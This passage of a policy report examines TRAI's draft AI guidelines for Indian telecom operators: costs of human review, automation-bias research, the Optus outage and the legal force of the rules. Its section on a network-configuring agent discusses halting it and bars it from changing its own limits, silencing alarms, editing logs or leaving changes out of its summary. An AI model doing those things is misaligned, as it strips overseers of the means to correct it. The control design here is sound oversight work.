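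Limits on individual masts may also fail to protect the whole network. If 300 neighbouring masts fell to half power, each would be within its limit, but people between them could lose their signal. The operator would need another limit on how many masts the software could turn down at once.

The third weakness is that a rollback can't undo what happened before the setting was restored. A 30-second failure during an emergency call may matter more than an hour of slow video. Where even a brief mistake would be unacceptable, the operator has to prevent the action altogether.

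#### Levels of autonomy

TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers, uses a scale from 0 to 5 to describe how far a network runs itself. The levels are manual operation (0), assisted operation (1), partial autonomy (2), conditional autonomy (3), high autonomy (4) and full autonomy (5). At higher levels, people generally hand over more of the analysis, decisions and execution to the network.

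The scale can help an operator notice when people's work needs to change. When software only recommends a new setting, an engineer decides whether to apply it, but software that applies the setting itself needs limits and alarms.

An autonomy level is not a risk tier, however. A program could schedule all office cleaning by itself and do very little harm, while one that only recommends changes to core routers could cause a national outage if engineers accepted its advice. A high autonomy level also does not show whether staff can override the system quickly, so TRAI would need separate evidence on that.

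### How many people review would take

Decisions about customers are usually slow enough for a person to review, but there may be far too many of them. The hypothetical spam filter from the earlier risk-tier example flags 13.95 million calls a day. Spending one minute on each would take 232,500 hours a day, or about 29,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Spam arrives seven days a week, so an operator whose staff worked five days would need about 40,700 employees, without allowing for breaks or holidays.

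Even this workforce couldn't approve the calls in time. Most callers would hang up before the minute was over, and reviewers would have no conversation to listen to before the call connected. So an operator that wants to block spam calls as they arrive has to automate the decision.

Reviewing phone numbers instead of individual calls would reduce the work. If each flagged number made 500 of the calls, there would be 27,900 numbers to check. At ten minutes each, this would take 4,650 hours, or about 580 people working eight hours each. That is expensive, but more realistic than reviewing every call. Reviewers would also have better information because they could see each number's whole pattern of calls.

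The table compares several kinds of review. Apart from the 13.95 million flags, the volumes are invented.

| Item for review | Number a day | Minutes each | People on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged call | 13,950,000 | 1 | 29,063 |
| Every flagged number | 27,900 | 10 | 581 |
| Customers' appeals | 4,950 | 10 | 103 |
| Proposed disconnections | 3,000 | 10 | 63 |
| Random sample of flagged calls | 2,400 | 1 | 5 |

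An operator could therefore afford to have someone approve every disconnection. It should, because disconnection seriously harms one person and can usually wait ten minutes. If cases rose sharply during a wave of fraud, the operator should add reviewers or limit the number of disconnections. Giving each case only two minutes would keep the queue short but leave reviewers too little time to judge it properly.

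A label on a call does much less harm, so a random sample is enough to monitor the filter as a whole. If 35% of flags were wrong, a sample of 2,400 would normally give an estimate between about 33% and 37%, provided the reviewers could tell which flags were wrong. Five people could therefore notice a serious decline within a day. The operator should also check extra calls from hospitals and couriers, since a small random sample might contain hardly any of them.

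But sampling does almost nothing for the individual caller. Reviewers would check about one flag in 5,800 and leave nearly all of the 4.95 million wrong ones uncorrected. Anyone who can identify a harmful decision therefore needs a way to appeal, even if the operator also samples. The table is based on an assumption of one appeal for every 1,000 wrong flags. There might be far fewer, and a manager could mistake the lack of appeals for evidence that the flags are accurate.

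The national committee wanted complaint channels to be clearly visible and available in several languages and formats, with responses within a reasonable time. The operator would also have to tell callers when it blocked their calls. It could play a short recorded message, although spammers would hear it too and could switch to another number. That risk seems acceptable, because without a message a hospital might not know its calls were failing.

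### A wrongly disconnected customer

A shopkeeper might make 300 short calls a day to arrange deliveries. Fraud-detection software could flag the number as a scammer's at 6 p.m. on a Friday.

With a human in the loop, an employee would review the number before the software disconnected it. The employee would need more than a fraud score of 94 out of 100. Useful facts would include how long the shopkeeper had held the number, whether anyone had complained about it, and whether people often returned the shopkeeper's calls. The employee could also ring the shopkeeper, which would probably settle the matter in a minute or two.

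If the number did belong to a scammer, waiting for the review could expose more people to fraud. The operator could reduce this risk by placing a temporary limit on calls from the number to people who had never called it. The customer could still receive bank passwords and reach emergency services while an employee examined the case.

A human on the loop would be little help here. A supervisor who saw that the software had disconnected 3,000 numbers that day, against 2,900 the day before, might reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong. The supervisor could catch a fault that disconnected 50,000 people, but would not notice one number disconnected by mistake.

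That leaves review after the fact, which the shopkeeper has to start without a working phone. The call centre may try to confirm the shopkeeper's identity by sending a code to the number the operator has cut off. Its staff may also see the words "suspected fraud" but have no power to reverse the decision. If the shopkeeper has to wait until a phone shop opens at 10 a.m. on Monday, and an employee there restores the number in five minutes, the operator's records might show a five-minute override even though the shopkeeper was without service for 64 hours.

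An operator applying Lahoti's override test should therefore measure time from the disconnection, not from the complaint. It should also provide a way to appeal that doesn't require the disconnected number, and authorise someone on duty at weekends to restore service. Lahoti said the main considerations for regulating AI include whether automated decisions can be reviewed and how grievances are handled.

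### An agent that changes network settings

AI agents pose a different problem because one instruction can lead to hundreds of actions. An engineer might tell an agent to reduce congestion around a cricket stadium during a match. The agent reads the traffic data, makes a plan, changes settings on 40 cells, checks the results and makes further changes.

"Human in the loop" could mean that a person approves almost any part of this. If the agent proposed 200 changes and an engineer spent three minutes on each, approval would take ten hours, and the match would be over by then. Approving only the goal would be quick, but the engineer would have little idea what the agent was about to do. It is probably best for the engineer to approve the plan. The engineer could agree to higher power on 12 named cells and a shift of some traffic to 28 others, and the agent would need approval again before doing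 anything else.

Steps that are harmless on their own can cause harm together. The agent might switch off one cell because a second covers the same streets, then point the second towards the stadium, leaving the streets without a signal. An automatic check should therefore assess the coverage that would remain after each change, as well as whether the agent is allowed to issue the command.

Stopping the agent is also more complicated than stopping a filter. If an engineer halts it after 90 of 200 changes, the network may be left in a state nobody planned. Reversing the 90 changes could also undo repairs that another engineer made in the meantime. The operator could save the settings beforehand and have the agent work on ten cells at a time, waiting 15 minutes between groups. The engineer could then stop it after any group and have only a few changes to reverse.

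Continuity should be easier at first, because engineers managed match days before they had the agent. It becomes harder if the operator reduces the team once the agent works well. Running one match day a year without the agent would show whether the remaining staff could still manage it.

The agent should have no permission to change its own limits, silence alarms or edit the logs. The engineer should also be able to read a record directly from the network equipment, because an engineer who has only the agent's summary can't notice a change that the summary leaves out.

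## Evidence on whether human overseers catch errors

A duty of human oversight protects customers only if the overseer notices that an AI system has gone wrong, judges correctly what it should have done, and acts before the harm occurs. If an engineer notices 80% of a traffic system's bad decisions, judges 80% of those correctly, and acts in time on 80% of the ones judged correctly, the engineer stops only about 51% of the bad decisions (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

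TRAI appears to assume that employees can carry out all three steps, since none of the press accounts of its draft mentions a duty to check whether they can.

### Automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's answer and check it less carefully than they would check their own work, which psychologists call automation bias. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of mistake that result. In an omission error, a person does nothing because the system gave no alert. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

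An engineer makes an omission error if they ignore customers' complaints about a dead mast because the fault predictor shows no warning. An employee who disconnects a shopkeeper because of a fraud score of 94, despite ten years of normal use on the account, makes a commission error.

According to Green, experts are susceptible to automation bias too, and studies have found that it persists after training and even after people are told to check the system's output. Automating part of a job can also make the rest harder and weaken people's skills.

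The problem is probably worse when errors are rare. In the earlier example of 3,000 proposed disconnections a day, each of the 63 reviewers would handle about 48 cases. If one proposal in 1,000 were wrong, a reviewer would see a mistake about once a month. A reviewer who approved every case without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time and might go weeks without wrongly disconnecting anyone. If all the reviewers did this, three customers a day, or about 1,100 a year, would wrongly lose their service.

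A heavy workload also encourages reviewers to skim cases to save time. Nearly every case they skim will turn out fine, so skimming comes to seem safe. They may never hear about the exceptions, because customers who are wrongly disconnected complain to the call centre.

### Green's review of oversight policies

Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of algorithms in the public sector, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Some policies restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, some required that officials have discretion to depart from the algorithm's advice, and some required "meaningful" oversight. Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require.

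Human overseers have erred both by accepting algorithms' outputs and by overriding them. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode algorithms, usually to detain defendants the algorithm had recommended releasing. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that oversight is good, and an operator shouldn't set its reviewers a target for overrides.

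None of the policies on "meaningful" oversight defined the term. TRAI's draft, as Free Press Journal reports it, has the same weakness because it doesn't define "appropriate" supervision.

Green also argues that an oversight rule can do harm by making people comfortable with a faulty system, and by shifting blame from those who chose it to the junior employee who was supposed to catch its mistakes. The draft partly avoids the second problem, because the operator would stay accountable for outcomes and couldn't satisfy TRAI by blaming a careless reviewer. But no rule described in the press accounts would stop the operator from blaming the reviewer internally.

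Green's review is limited evidence about telecoms. It is one scholar's reading of the research and gives no pooled estimate of how often people catch errors. It covers people reviewing an algorithm's individual decisions as it makes them, in settings such as courts and welfare offices. This is quite close to reviewing a disconnection for fraud, but the review tells us little about automatic limits on a mast's power.

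### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together did a task.

People working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

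The second figure matters more for oversight. An operator that already has a fraud filter wants to know whether adding a reviewer improves on the filter, and the answer depended heavily on how good the people were at the task:

| Comparison with the better of the two alone | *g* |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

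Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants drawn from the same pool used the same interface for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs. The AI was right 73% of the time on both of these tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

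The AI made 27 mistakes per 100 cases on each task. When people made the final decision, mistakes rose to 31 for hotel reviews and fell to 10 for birds. For hotel reviews, people must have changed more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the AI, which seems plausible.

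An operator's employee who can call the shopkeeper and check the account's history may be in the same position as the bird-watchers. An engineer who has to confirm a forecast based on readings from 50,000 radio units, with no other information, is probably closer to someone guessing at hotel reviews. Requiring that engineer's signature would add delay and might make the decisions worse.

These accuracy averages can't show how well people catch the rare, very harmful mistakes that oversight is largely meant to prevent. A reviewer could lower a system's average accuracy and still be well worth employing, for example by wrongly holding up 40 harmless network changes but stopping one that would have cut off a city.

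#### Newer models

The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered generative AI, the technology behind current chatbots and agents. They used 1,955 results from 420 papers that hardly overlapped with the earlier set. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each of three stages.

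The pattern was much the same as in 2024. People with generative AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The 2024 figure was −0.23, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference doesn't establish a decline.

The evidence suggests that more capable models haven't removed the problem. They could well make it worse, because as AI improves, it outperforms its human reviewers on more tasks. Operators may then need to rely less on human approval of individual decisions and more on limits, outcome measurements and appeals.

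People and AI got better results when they handled separate parts of a task, so an engineer might do better to check emergency coverage with a separate tool than to review everything an agent has done. The evidence on explanations is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations from the AI made no significant difference, but in 2026 they found that AI help improved people's performance more, compared with working alone, when the AI explained itself. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more. An operator should test explanations on its own staff before counting them as a safeguard.

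### Would trained engineers do better?

Network engineers have some advantages over the participants in most experiments. They know the equipment, can consult alarms and colleagues, and face real consequences for mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues report that, in the 2026 analysis, workers recruited through online task platforms benefited less from AI than other participants. This is a reason to think that such experiments understate what professionals can do, but the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of participant type.

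Other differences suggest the opposite. People stay alert when an AI is wrong 27% of the time, but a network tool might be wrong once in 1,000 decisions. An engineer may also watch the same system for years, while an experiment may last an hour. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their 2026 estimates don't establish longer-term effects, such as whether people keep their skills.

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which resembles a human in the loop. The analysis is much weaker evidence of how well an engineer on the loop, who has to recognise trouble from a screen of alarms, would catch errors.

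The experiments are therefore a fairly good guide to reviewing fraud cases but a poor one to work in the control room. Real failures are more informative there, although investigators usually study only the cases in which staff missed something.

### Optus: the alarms that staff explained away

The Optus emergency-call failure of 18 September 2025, discussed earlier for its low risk rating, is also relevant to human oversight, although it was not an AI failure. Alarms went off and trained staff saw them, but the fault still lasted almost 14 hours.

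Optus's board commissioned Kerry Schott's review, which was separate from the regulator's investigation. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post that quotes the review at length, lists the ten mistakes the review identified. Some engineers missed project meetings where they should have assessed the effects of the work. The plan didn't clearly include moving traffic away from the firewall first. Nokia chose a procedure from 2022 that also lacked this step, and the three peer reviewers didn't notice the omission.

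If three reviewers each had an independent 70% chance of spotting such a gap, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. But they read the same document, and each may have relied on the others. An operator that adds a second and third approver for an AI system's decisions could easily overestimate how much protection they add.

Once Nokia isolated the firewall, ordinary calls found another route but emergency calls did not. Staff then had several chances to discover the fault:

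| Warning | Response |
|---|---|
| A Nokia alert during the upgrade | Nokia's engineers assumed the upgrade had caused a false alarm |
| An Optus alert during the upgrade | Optus's engineers asked Nokia whether the upgrade explained it, and nobody investigated further |
| More calls failing after the upgrade | The engineers checking the work did not notice |
| Figures on emergency calls | Optus combined them for the whole country, so they couldn't reveal a regional fault |
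| Customers' reports to call centres | Senior teams remained unaware for more than 13 hours |

The last row comes from Vercoe, in *Optus criticised for failures in fatal emergency call outage*, and the others from Surfing Complexity.

An Indian operator that monitored its AI traffic software only through national averages could miss a loss of service across a whole district. If a region made 2% of the operator's emergency calls and 75% of those failed, the national failure rate would rise by only 1.5 percentage points.

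The review called it "astounding" that staff could overlook alerts because of ongoing upgrade work. Surfing Complexity replies that such signals are often ambiguous and that the review never asked why the engineers' choices made sense to them at the time. The reply is persuasive, because if 49 of every 50 alerts during upgrades are harmless, an engineer who dismisses them all is right 98% of the time. Telling engineers to be more careful won't change those odds, but it might help to require a successful test call in the affected area before an upgrade can be closed.

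Some engineers had skipped the meetings, so the blog's claim that none of the ten mistakes involved a failure to follow a process is slightly overstated. But the blog is right that the engineer who did the upgrade was following a procedure that others had selected and reviewed.

Recent upgrades of this type had left the firewall connected. This time, the network engineer had doubts about the procedure and isolated the firewall as a precaution but didn't divert its traffic, which blocked the emergency calls. A person who stops an AI system can cause similar harm if the fallback isn't already running.

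If senior teams were unaware of the fault for more than 13 of the almost 14 hours, most of the delay was in finding it, and the rest of the response took less than an hour. Working out how many calls were affected took even longer. Australia's communications department, DITRDCSA, told a parliamentary committee that Optus notified it at 2:45 p.m. on 18 September. Seven minutes later, Optus said it had fixed the problem, which might have affected up to 10 emergency calls. The department learned at about 3:30 p.m. the next day that more than 600 calls had been affected.

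Accounts differ on how many deaths were linked to the outage. The department linked it to three, while The Nightly, reporting on the review in December, gave two. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* says four were initially linked to it. A link does not establish that the person would have survived if the call had gone through.

Information Age also reports that Optus's chairman promised financial penalties for staff held accountable, and "termination in appropriate cases". Some penalties may be fair, but engineers who expect to lose their jobs over a missed alarm may be slower to admit missing it, and the operator needs to know quickly.

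We can't judge from one failure how often network staff catch faults. Staff at many operators presumably catch problems every night that nobody writes about. But the case does show that an alarm, a trained team and a written procedure together are not enough.

### When oversight works

Human overseers do catch some errors. In the bird experiment, they removed 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes per 100 cases. Green acknowledges an evaluation from Allegheny County, in the United States, which found that staff were able to override many of the errors made by a child-welfare screening tool. A defender of TRAI's draft could reasonably say that the failures show how to design the oversight duty, and that an operator can give its staff what they need to carry it out well.

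They would need at least four things: information that doesn't come from the AI system itself, practice in recognising its mistakes, enough time, and the power to stop it. The press accounts of the draft cover these unevenly:

| Condition | What the draft requires, as reported | How an operator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Nothing specific | Can staff ring the customer, or read the equipment directly? |
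| Practice | Nothing specific | How many deliberately planted errors do staff catch? |
| Time | Nothing specific | How long does each case get in the busiest hour? |
| Power to stop the system | Employees must intervene when it is wrong (Kumar) | Can the night shift stop it without asking a manager? |

Even the last requirement is incomplete, because an employee with a duty to intervene may not have the authority to switch the system off. Lahoti's override test comes closer, but he set it out in a speech. The draft seems to leave the other conditions to each operator's AI policy.

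Planted errors measure reviewers' attention and help to keep it up. An operator could add invented cases to its reviewers' queue, such as a proposal to disconnect a hospital, and ensure that none could take effect. With one planted case in every 50, each reviewer would see about one a day, compared with one real mistake a month. If the reviewers caught 70 out of 100 planted cases, their true catch rate for such cases would probably lie between 61% and 79%. The planted cases would have to resemble real mistakes, or reviewers would learn to spot them as fakes.

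Green proposes that public agencies show evidence that their planned oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. TRAI could add a similar requirement to the validation that the draft already calls for, without creating a new procedure. For any system that relies on human review, the operator could test the reviewers and the software together.

For example, an operator could test reviewers on 1,000 past cases in which the software proposed disconnecting a customer for fraud and the operator now knows that 50 of those proposals were wrong. Reviewers who didn't know the answers might stop 35 of the 50 wrongful disconnections but also spare 20 of the 950 real fraudsters. The designated officer could then decide whether protecting 35 customers was worth leaving 20 fraudsters connected for longer, which it probably would be. If the reviewers stopped only five of the 50, the officer should refuse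 to count the review as a safeguard, and the operator would have to improve the software or stop it from disconnecting people.

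## Whether the guidelines would bind operators

TRAI's final guidelines could be advisory or legally binding, depending on the legal power TRAI uses to issue them. None of the press accounts names that power or establishes whether the draft uses "shall" or "should" in its provisions for operators.

The journalists' own wording suggests that the guidelines would be compulsory. Kumar writes that operators "will have to" set up a committee, and the Free Press Journal headline calls human oversight and incident reporting mandatory. The article itself adds that the proposals "have not yet become binding requirements", which implies that they could. But the official title, as Prokerala gives it, begins with "Guidelines", and the stated aim of more "clarity, predictability and accountability" is as consistent with advice as with binding rules.

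### Five legal instruments

TRAI's powers come from the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India Act 1997 (the TRAI Act), while the central government controls licences and authorisations. Between them they have five ways to tell operators what to do about AI:

| Instrument | Who issues it | Main legal basis | Penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | TRAI | No separate power in the TRAI Act | None of its own |
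| Recommendation | TRAI, to the government | Section 11(1)(a), TRAI Act | None, and the government may reject it |
| Direction | TRAI, to operators | Section 13, TRAI Act | A fine under section 29 |
| Regulation | TRAI | Section 36, TRAI Act | Any financial disincentive the regulation contains |
| Licence or authorisation condition | Central government | Telegraph Act 1885 or Telecommunications Act 2023 | Penalties under the licence or the 2023 Act |

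If TRAI issued its "guidelines" under section 13, they would be a direction despite their name, and operators would have to follow them.

A recommendation can propose strict rules, but it does not put them into force. TRAI's 2023 recommendations on AI, for example, proposed binding obligations, but the government did not enact them, so operators had no new duties.

TRAI can issue **a direction** to one operator or to all of them, but only on the matters in section 11(1)(b), which include service quality and compliance with licence terms. Operators can challenge a direction. BSNL, for example, appealed against one issued in December 2003 and won before the telecom tribunal, TDSAT, less than four months later, according to the judgment text on LawLens.

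A regulation sets general rules for the industry. It must be consistent with the Act and the government's rules under it (LawX, *Section 36 of The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India Act, 1997*, 1997), and it goes before Parliament under section 37 (India Code, *The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India Act, 1997*, 1997). TRAI can include financial disincentives in a regulation. Its 2009 regulation on service quality set them for operators whose dropped mobile calls averaged more than 2% a month, according to the judgment text on LatestLaws.

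Even a binding rule can take years to enforce against an operator that resists. In February 2009, TRAI sent a cable company, Polimer Cable Network, a formal notice to explain itself, citing sections 11 and 13 together with its interconnection regulations. The tribunal ruled on the company's appeal in March 2010, and TRAI then went to the Supreme Court, according to Supreme Court Observer's *TRAI's Power to Enforce Telecom Regulations*.

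Breaching a licence condition carries the largest penalties, but TRAI can only recommend such conditions. Under the Telecommunications Act 2023, the maximum civil penalty for breaching the terms of an authorisation is ₹50 million. The government has been bringing the Act into force in stages, and for now operators with old licences still face the penalties in those licences.

TRAI's 2026 proposals on AI that detects spam are draft regulations, Board Stewardship reported. An operator could therefore have to follow binding rules on how its spam filter treats calls, but only advisory guidelines on who approves the filter and how staff supervise it.

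TRAI could also make part of the AI guidelines compulsory and leave the rest as advice. Section 12 of the TRAI Act lets it demand information from operators in writing. It could use this power to collect reports of serious incidents even if board approval stayed voluntary.

### If a board never approved a policy

If the final text is only a guideline, an operator whose directors never approve an AI policy would not owe a fine. TRAI could ask the directors why they had not approved one, and the operator might be embarrassed if the answer became public. The directors would still have their ordinary duties under company law.

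If TRAI imposed the duty through a direction, an operator that breached it could face a fine under section 29 of the TRAI Act. The maximum is ₹100,000 for a first offence and ₹200,000 for a later one, plus up to ₹200,000 for each day the breach continues, according to Indian Kanoon's *Section 29 in The Telecom Regulatory Authority Of India Act, 1997* (1997). TRAI can't impose the fine itself and must file a complaint with a court.

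Daily fines could add up to far more than the initial fine. At the maximum rate, an operator that went a full year without a policy would owe ₹100,000 + 365 × ₹200,000, or ₹73.1 million. If it approved a policy as soon as TRAI complained, it might owe little more than ₹100,000, which is trivial for a national operator.

Section 29 is an even weaker deterrent for mistakes that TRAI may never discover. In the earlier example, an operator saved ₹5 million by underrating a system's risk and had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, so the penalty had to exceed ₹50 million to deter it. The maximum for a first offence is ₹100,000, one five-hundredth of that amount.

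Directors could also be liable, because Section 30 extends a company's offence to the people in charge of its business unless they can show that they did not know about it or took due care to prevent it. Directors would find it hard to show that they did not know, since the board would have to approve the policy.

If the guidelines became a regulation, the penalty for non-compliance would depend on what TRAI wrote into it. If they became a licence condition, the government could impose a civil penalty and, in an extreme case, suspend or revoke the operator's right to provide service. It is very unlikely to suspend or revoke a large operator's right over a missing document, because millions of customers would lose their connections.

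The operator would also find its other AI duties harder to carry out. It would have no agreed criteria for risk tiers, and a designated officer could still approve systems but would have no standard for refusing one.

### The call-drop judgment

Courts can strike down binding rules, and TRAI lost an important case over a regulation it issued in October 2015. The regulation made mobile operators compensate customers for dropped calls. The rate was ₹1 a call for the first three a day, according to Bar and Bench's *supreme court strikes call drop regulations*.

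Operators and their association, COAI, challenged the regulation in the Delhi High Court and lost. They appealed, and the Supreme Court struck the regulation down on 11 May 2016 in *Cellular Operators Association of India v. Telecom Regulatory Authority of India* (Nariman, 2016).

The court first objected that the regulation treated every dropped call as the operator's failure, although a customer can also cause a call to drop. A strict penalty on that basis was "manifestly arbitrary and unreasonable", according to India Environment Portal's *Judgement of the Supreme Court of India regarding call drop compensation* (2016), and could give an unjustified windfall to a customer who was at fault.

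The regulation was also hard to reconcile with TRAI's own 2% limit on dropped calls. An operator that dropped 150,000 of 10 million calls in a day, or 1.5%, would meet the quality standard, yet it could owe its customers up to ₹150,000. The High Court had seen no conflict, because the 2% limit applied to the whole network while the compensation went to individuals. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning and found that the regulation was not based on any factual data, as SCC Online (2016) reported. The High Court's distinction has some merit as policy, since a good network average doesn't help someone whose calls keep dropping, but TRAI has to follow the Supreme Court's view.

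Section 11(4) of the TRAI Act requires TRAI to be transparent in exercising its powers. The operators won partly because TRAI breached this duty, according to Law and Other Things' *Supreme Court on Pre-Legislative Consultation* (2016).

These failings made the regulation unconstitutional. Article 14 guarantees equality before the law, which Indian courts read as a ban on arbitrary state action, and Article 19(1)(g) protects the freedom to carry on a business. The court accepted that the regulation might have served the public interest but found that TRAI had made it "without intelligent care and deliberation", according to the case summary from the Supreme Court of India (2016).

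### What the judgment would mean for AI rules

The objection about fault seems unlikely to defeat the duty to have a board-approved policy, because approval depends only on the operator's own board, while a call can drop for reasons outside the operator's control.

Accountability for outcomes is more open to legal challenge. The hypothetical fault predictor discussed earlier missed 100 equipment failures a month while working as expected. If TRAI automatically made the operator pay for every missed failure, the operator could argue that TRAI was repeating its mistake of 2015. A penalty for skipping the tests or ignoring their results would be much easier to defend because it would depend on something the operator did wrong.

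TRAI would also need facts, because the judgment makes a rule based on supposition risky, though it does not require TRAI to wait for a disaster. TRAI could cite the outages at Rogers and Optus to show that poor risk ratings can have severe effects, although neither was an AI failure. It has less evidence of how often AI causes harm in Indian networks, which its proposed incident reports could provide. This is a good argument for making incident reporting compulsory first and deciding on heavier duties after a year or two of reports.

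The AI rules could also conflict with TRAI's existing quality standards. If AI software dropped some calls but the operator stayed within its quality limits, a penalty for those calls under the AI rules would invite the objection that succeeded in 2016. TRAI could avoid this by limiting the AI rules to harms that its quality standards don't cover, such as wrongful disconnections.

An operator might also argue that TRAI has no power over how a company organises its management. COAI challenged TRAI's jurisdiction in the call-drop case as well. TRAI could answer that testing and supervising traffic software is part of ensuring service quality. That argument is convincing for systems that can interrupt service, but less so for a chatbot that explains tariffs. Each duty will be easier to defend if TRAI ties it clearly to a function in section 11(1)(b).

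TRAI should publish its answers to the main objections along with the final text. Without them, the four-week consultation would be weak evidence that the regulator had considered the comments.

### Should the rules be compulsory?

The national AI guidelines favour voluntary measures and the least burdensome instrument that will work. At an event before the AI summit, TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, also stressed voluntary commitments and self-certification, in which companies declare their own compliance, according to Board Stewardship's *TRAI Chief Anil Kumar Lahoti Urges Resilient AI Infrastructure & Strong Self-Regulation*.

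Reliance Jio went further in its 2022 response to TRAI's consultation, objecting even to non-binding recommendations before two conditions were met (RJIL, 2022). It argued that TRAI should consider releasing "any recommendation" on AI in telecoms only once there were principles of responsible AI and an advisory body to help sector regulators get developers of high-risk AI to adopt them. The government has since published seven national principles, which arguably meets one of the conditions, but this doesn't show what Jio thinks of the 2026 draft.

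The best reason to wait before binding operators is that an early rule can lock in a poor method, while guidelines are easier to correct. If TRAI had required a person to approve every automated decision, for example, operators would have had to switch off useful spam filters.

The case for making the guidelines binding starts with how much depends on telecom networks, which are critical infrastructure. When an operator's network fails, people who never chose that operator can also suffer, because they can't reach its customers. The operator bears only part of the loss, so it has too little reason to prevent failures.

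Customers also cannot inspect the systems. They can compare operators' prices and coverage but not how often each one's fraud filter disconnects innocent people, so a more careful operator gains little competitive advantage. Lahoti said in September that consumers' trust depends partly on "effective redressal when something goes wrong", The Pioneer reported. A customer can hardly seek redress for an automated decision without knowing it was made.

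Much of the disagreement is about whether operators would adopt these controls without being required to. The nearest Indian evidence is the Reserve Bank of India's 2025 survey, in which few of the financial firms using AI kept audit logs or audited their systems regularly. Many of those firms were new to AI, so national telecom operators may well do better. But the survey makes it hard to assume that good practice will spread by itself.

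The industry's view of the 2026 draft is not yet known. Comments were due by 27 November, and there is no sign that TRAI extended the deadline. As of early December, no submission from COAI, Jio, Airtel, Vodafone Idea or any consumer or digital-rights group appears to be public. COAI said in 2022 that legislation on AI would be premature, but it was responding to a different document, so its comment can't be treated as a response to this draft.

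### The missing cost estimate

The draft gives no estimate of compliance costs, EconoTimes reported, and Baburajan, who expects new spending, gives no figures either.

A rough calculation shows why the total matters less than who pays it. Suppose each of the three assessments takes ten days of staff time per system, and a day costs ₹10,000. These figures are invented:

| Operator | AI systems | Cost of one round of assessments | Customers | Cost per customer |
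|---|---|---|---|---|
| National operator | 60 | ₹18 million | 300 million | ₹0.06 |
| Small internet provider | 2 | ₹600,000 | 4,000 | ₹150 |

The small provider pays 2,500 times as much per customer. Even if assessing each of its simpler systems took only one day, it would still pay ₹15 per customer, or 250 times as much. A shared template or a lighter duty for low-risk systems would therefore help small firms far more than national ones.

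Spending ₹18 million a year would be worthwhile for the national operator if it prevented one ₹60 million outage about every three years. TRAI could ask operators for their real costs and outage losses before it makes anything binding. Those figures would also give it some of the factual data that the call-drop regulation lacked.
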